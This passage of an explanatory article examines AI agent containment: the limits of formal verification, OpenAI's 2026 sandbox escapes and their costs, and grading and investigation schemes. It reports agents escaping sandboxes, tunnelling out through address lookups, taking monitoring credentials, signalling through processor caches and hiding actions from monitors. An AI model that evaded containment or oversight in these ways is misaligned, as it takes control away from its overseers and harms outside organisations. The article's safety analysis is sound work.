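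The proof also doesn't cover flaws in Python, the operating system or the hardware, or leaks through timing. Moon and Varshney cite, for example, Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for almost a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) has a similar gap. It proposes machine-checked proofs that an agent's add-ons stay within a declared list of permissions, but leaves the layer underneath to the sandbox. In principle, engineers could combine proofs about add-ons, frameworks and kernels, but they would have to show that each layer guarantees what the proof above it assumes.

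Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining issue, how well the running code matches the specification, depends on engineering effort and not on how capable the AI is. This is true, but a more capable agent may be better at finding any mismatch, as with the assumptions behind seL4.

A safety rule can also hold only because it has nothing to check, as happened in one of Moon and Varshney's experiments. One of their two test agents was supposed to read only approved documents. The template for the safety rules had a place to record tool calls but none for documents. When the language model writing the specification was not given the agent's code, it recorded documents as tool calls, so the rule had something to check. When it was given the code, it left that record empty, and the rule that every entry must be on the approved list was true because there were no entries. This specification passed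 all three of Moon and Varshney's checks for bad specifications, two of which involved deliberately breaking the proof to see whether Dafny would detect it. They recommend also checking that each rule applies to something.

Even a good specification covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and the real world can rarely be described that way. It discusses a proposed DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof could show that the machine refuses every sequence on a list, but to prove that it refuses every sequence that would make people ill, somebody would first have to write down the relevant biology as a complete set of rules.

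Moon and Varshney exclude effects that depend on what an output means to people, such as deception and manipulation. Their framework can prove that a message went to a permitted address, but the message can still persuade its reader to do something dangerous. The framework would also allow a map that wrongly shows a valley as safe from flooding, as long as the file and its folder were permitted.

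The finished mapping program will also leave the folder, because customers will run it on their own computers. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no general method can determine whether a program will ever do harm. The company could respond by requiring the agent to supply a proof with every program, for instance that the program never uses the network and writes only its own map files, and refusing any program whose proof fails an automatic check. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. A supporter of provable safety recommends it in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and argues that the halting problem is no obstacle because "we don't need to verify general software". Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the company could check the proofs even if the agent were far more capable than its staff. The staff would still have to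 find out for themselves whether the maps were accurate.

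## Cost, standards and organisational discipline

Programmers have long known how to prevent memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Java, a language that rules out most of them, came out in 1995. Yet in 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were still memory errors. The errors persisted because older languages were faster and rewriting working software is expensive.

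Whether such a problem counts as solved depends on why people don't use the solution. A company that neglects a practical remedy has a management problem, but if the remedy would make the work impossible or ruinously slow, engineers still need to invent a better one. OpenAI's repairs after July 2026 are good evidence of which is true of AI containment, because the company suddenly had to adopt restrictions it had previously done without.

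### What the repairs cost

OpenAI says its original controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it then understood about the threat. Some research tasks needed a browser or packages. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a package service was "entirely unnecessary". He would have had them ask a person, or an agent outside the sandbox, to put the packages in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

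The staff time needed for Keirstead's arrangement depends heavily on how much the requests overlap. If 30,000 agents each ask for three packages and a person spends two minutes checking each request, the work takes 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half for one employee. If the 90,000 requests involve only 500 different packages and staff check each package once, it takes about 17 hours. A fixed test such as ExploitGym is probably closer to the 17-hour case, and open-ended research to the 3,000-hour one.

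On July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it began requiring small virtual machines for every workload on the affected research platform. It initially blocked all outbound connections, and it blocked and then removed the package service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of other workloads still had to be moved to the new environments.

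OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the repairs also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next flagship model. OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The computing power that used to run 100 agents would therefore run about 83 with monitoring (100 ÷ 1.2).

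OpenAI's first round of repairs left a gap. On September 20, the company was training an agent to identify the author of a blog post from clues, a task unrelated to hacking. OpenAI had cut off the agent's internet access, but the service that looks up internet addresses still forwarded queries to the outside, and the agent used it to consult a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorised access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its improvements in August. Security engineers have known for more than twenty years that address lookups can carry data out of a closed network, so the gap was a lapse in ordinary practice.

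OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together, the two pauses took up about a third of the 73 days from July 20 to October 1, though neither stopped all of the company's research.

Since training resumed, the models have browsed what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large store of saved web pages, instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training or "most evaluation". This largely bears out Keirstead, because OpenAI took only about ten weeks to replace most of the access it had previously allowed.

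OpenAI kept some connections to the offline environment for metrics, logging and authentication, so it is not air-gapped. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of the environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost all the services behind those connections. Agents also escaped from virtual machines, which had held in July, and communicated between isolated tasks through a processor's cache, which the Department of Defense would have called a covert timing channel in 1985.

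Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) says OpenAI gave these agents code and configuration details. A contained agent would normally lack that help. The company fixed what they found, and makes the fairly modest claim that they discovered no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts a full air gap would be worth the cost of stationing research teams at data centres. It also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who thinks sandboxing is harder than it sounds but tractable.

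For training, the known remedy was expensive but affordable, at least for one of the richest AI companies. It is much less useful for products, because a customer who wants an agent to book a flight needs it to use the airline's live website. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes relying heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains access to the outside world. Strict containment is therefore most practical during research, and OpenAI has to loosen it for paid products.

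### Eleven days between the alert and the escape

On June 27, responders correctly traced an alert to OpenAI's own agents, but OpenAI let the tests continue, and on July 8 agents were back on the internet. Money doesn't explain why the tests continued, because stopping one evaluation on June 27 would have cost far less than the two pauses that followed.

The response on July 5 was better, and competent by ordinary standards. Staff took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the vendor about the flaw the next day. A company that had found a human intruder might have done the same and then resumed work. But OpenAI's intruders were agents it had launched itself, and when the tests resumed on July 7, it was launching more like them.

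Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The leaders of the July investigation did not understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

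OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit one category. An agent that leaves a note for another agent may look like a curiosity to an alignment researcher and a minor misuse of storage to a security engineer. The company now plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and to decide in advance who may pause an experiment.

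### Normal accidents and aircraft carriers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He was writing after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow blamed the combination of complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, which means that each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to work out what is happening.

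The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this theory to the July breach. The breach was certainly complex in Perrow's sense, because a store for software packages had linked spreadsheet exercises, cybersecurity tests and the open internet. But the coupling was loose for most of the affair. OpenAI had eleven days to act on a correct diagnosis, far more time than the operators at Three Mile Island had. Events became tightly coupled only once the agents were spreading through Hugging Face's servers.

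Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents. OpenAI's experience fits this warning well. Agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool in July, and the logging connections it kept in the autumn turned out to be possible ways out.

Another group of researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. In one case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

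On an aircraft carrier, a missing tool stops operations until somebody shows that the deck is safe. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had a more serious warning and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is similar to the carrier's, since teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The September escape was an early test of the new system. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff stopped the run about two hours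 late. Detection had improved greatly since June, but the response to alerts was still slow.

High-reliability practice may not transfer completely. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, whereas an AI developer may have a more capable model every few months. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow. Even so, Perrow's theory did not make it inevitable that OpenAI would resume the tests on July 7.

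Perrow thought society should abandon technologies that could cause catastrophic accidents and could not be made simpler. The Foundation for American Innovation argues instead that limited accidents are worth having because people learn from them. It cites the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, officials announced the first computer emergency response team, with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took more than fifteen years.

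The argument works if accidents stay minor and organisations learn the general lesson. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so outsiders were bearing some of the harm. OpenAI had removed the package service, but it overlooked another supporting service that could also reach the internet.

### Grades for sandboxes

Established engineering fields rely on ratings, certificates, independent tests and accident investigators rather than leaving each company to judge its own work. Computer security has had the Common Criteria certification scheme since the 1990s, which combined the Orange Book with European and Canadian standards. A manufacturer states what its product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national authority issues the certificate. The assurance levels run from 1 to 7.

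A higher Common Criteria assurance level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is harder to break. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned level 4 in 2002, but its security claims assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile and made only casual attempts to get around the controls. A sandbox with the same certificate would be nearly useless against a determined agent, and a buyer could not learn this from the level alone.

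The scheme works better for the chips in bank cards and passports, which have to resist hostile owners. Laboratories attack the chips and score how much time, expertise and equipment a successful attack needs. But in 2017 Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards after researchers found a flaw in their certified chips. Certification suits chips partly because they change slowly. An evaluation may take a year or more and covers one version, so it can't keep up with a browser that gets a security update every week.

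RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades defences by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. RAND judged that AI developers could not yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have made some progress at lower levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for its weights intended to stop most attackers without government backing. The protections were not intended to stop sophisticated insiders, the attackers that an AI agent with broad access most resembles.

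A grade that specifies the attacker would suit containment well, but the attacker is the model inside the sandbox, so the grade would lapse whenever the developer trained a stronger model. A tester would then have to repeat thousands of serious escape attempts to justify a new grade.

The agent sandbox taxonomy, published in March 2026, is the scheme closest to what a buyer of sandboxes needs. It scores seven layers separately, from machine isolation to the network, passwords and logs. The project has scored 26 products, but it inferred nearly all the scores from documentation, without testing. The taxonomy is the source of the 0 to 4 scale that Coder's chief executive described in TechRadar. Coder operates in this market and could benefit if customers began comparing sandboxes, though he is candid about the taxonomy's weaknesses.

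| Scheme | What it grades | What a higher grade means | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A security product | More thorough examination | Licensed laboratory and national authority |
| RAND's levels | Protection of model weights | Resists a more capable attacker | No certifying body of its own |
| Agent sandbox taxonomy | Each layer of a sandbox | Enforcement that is harder to get around | Its own project, mostly from documentation |

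In the taxonomy, a score of 2 means that software enforces a limit but an operator can change it. A sandbox counts as protected against data theft if its file, network and password layers all score at least 2. The Coder executive estimates from public accounts that OpenAI's July sandbox would score 2 for its network layer and 0 or 1 for passwords. The sandbox would therefore have failed on passwords but, worryingly, the network layer that the agents defeated would have passed.

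When several products cover the same layer, the taxonomy recommends taking the highest score. That is reasonable if an agent has to get past every product, but wrong if it can choose between routes. Suppose the mapping company's virtual machine refuses every connection except one and scores 3, while the package server at the other end of that connection scores 2. The agent only has to defeat the server, so the network layer should score 2.

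The Coder executive points out that the taxonomy doesn't score what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alarm reaches a person. Most of what went wrong at OpenAI in June falls into those two gaps. To fill them, he proposes a system modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island. He wants automatic shutdown first, then a safety officer at each developer who can stop a run, and an outside body above both to audit them.

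### Official guidance and outside investigators

Following the official guidance in place before the breach might not have prevented it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, which recommends refusing network traffic by default and allowing exceptions. OpenAI's setup was broadly similar, and the package service was the exception. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Its separate AI Risk Management Framework covers how organisations manage risk and sets no technical grade for a sandbox.

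In 2025 AISI released a sandboxing toolkit for people who test agents. It treats isolating the tools, the host machine and the network as separate choices. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents. The Act's voluntary code of practice, also from 2025, counts theft or sabotage by a model itself as an insider threat and lists sandboxes among the remedies. These documents prompt developers to consider containment, but they don't provide a test of whether a particular sandbox will contain a particular model.

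Voluntary independent testing has begun. METR and Redwood Research piloted a review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

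Accident investigation is even less developed. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and interview staff whether or not the airline agrees, and it publishes its findings so that every airline can use them. METR could study the July breach only because OpenAI gave it access, on terms that excluded assessing how well the safeguards had worked. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI says there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach.

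METR has proposed a system closer to the aviation model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that developers would log every serious incident, and outside researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also check whether the developer's planned remedy addressed the cause. There would be many cases to investigate, since a METR report published in May documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, so if future pauses were that short, training would restart well before the investigators had finished.
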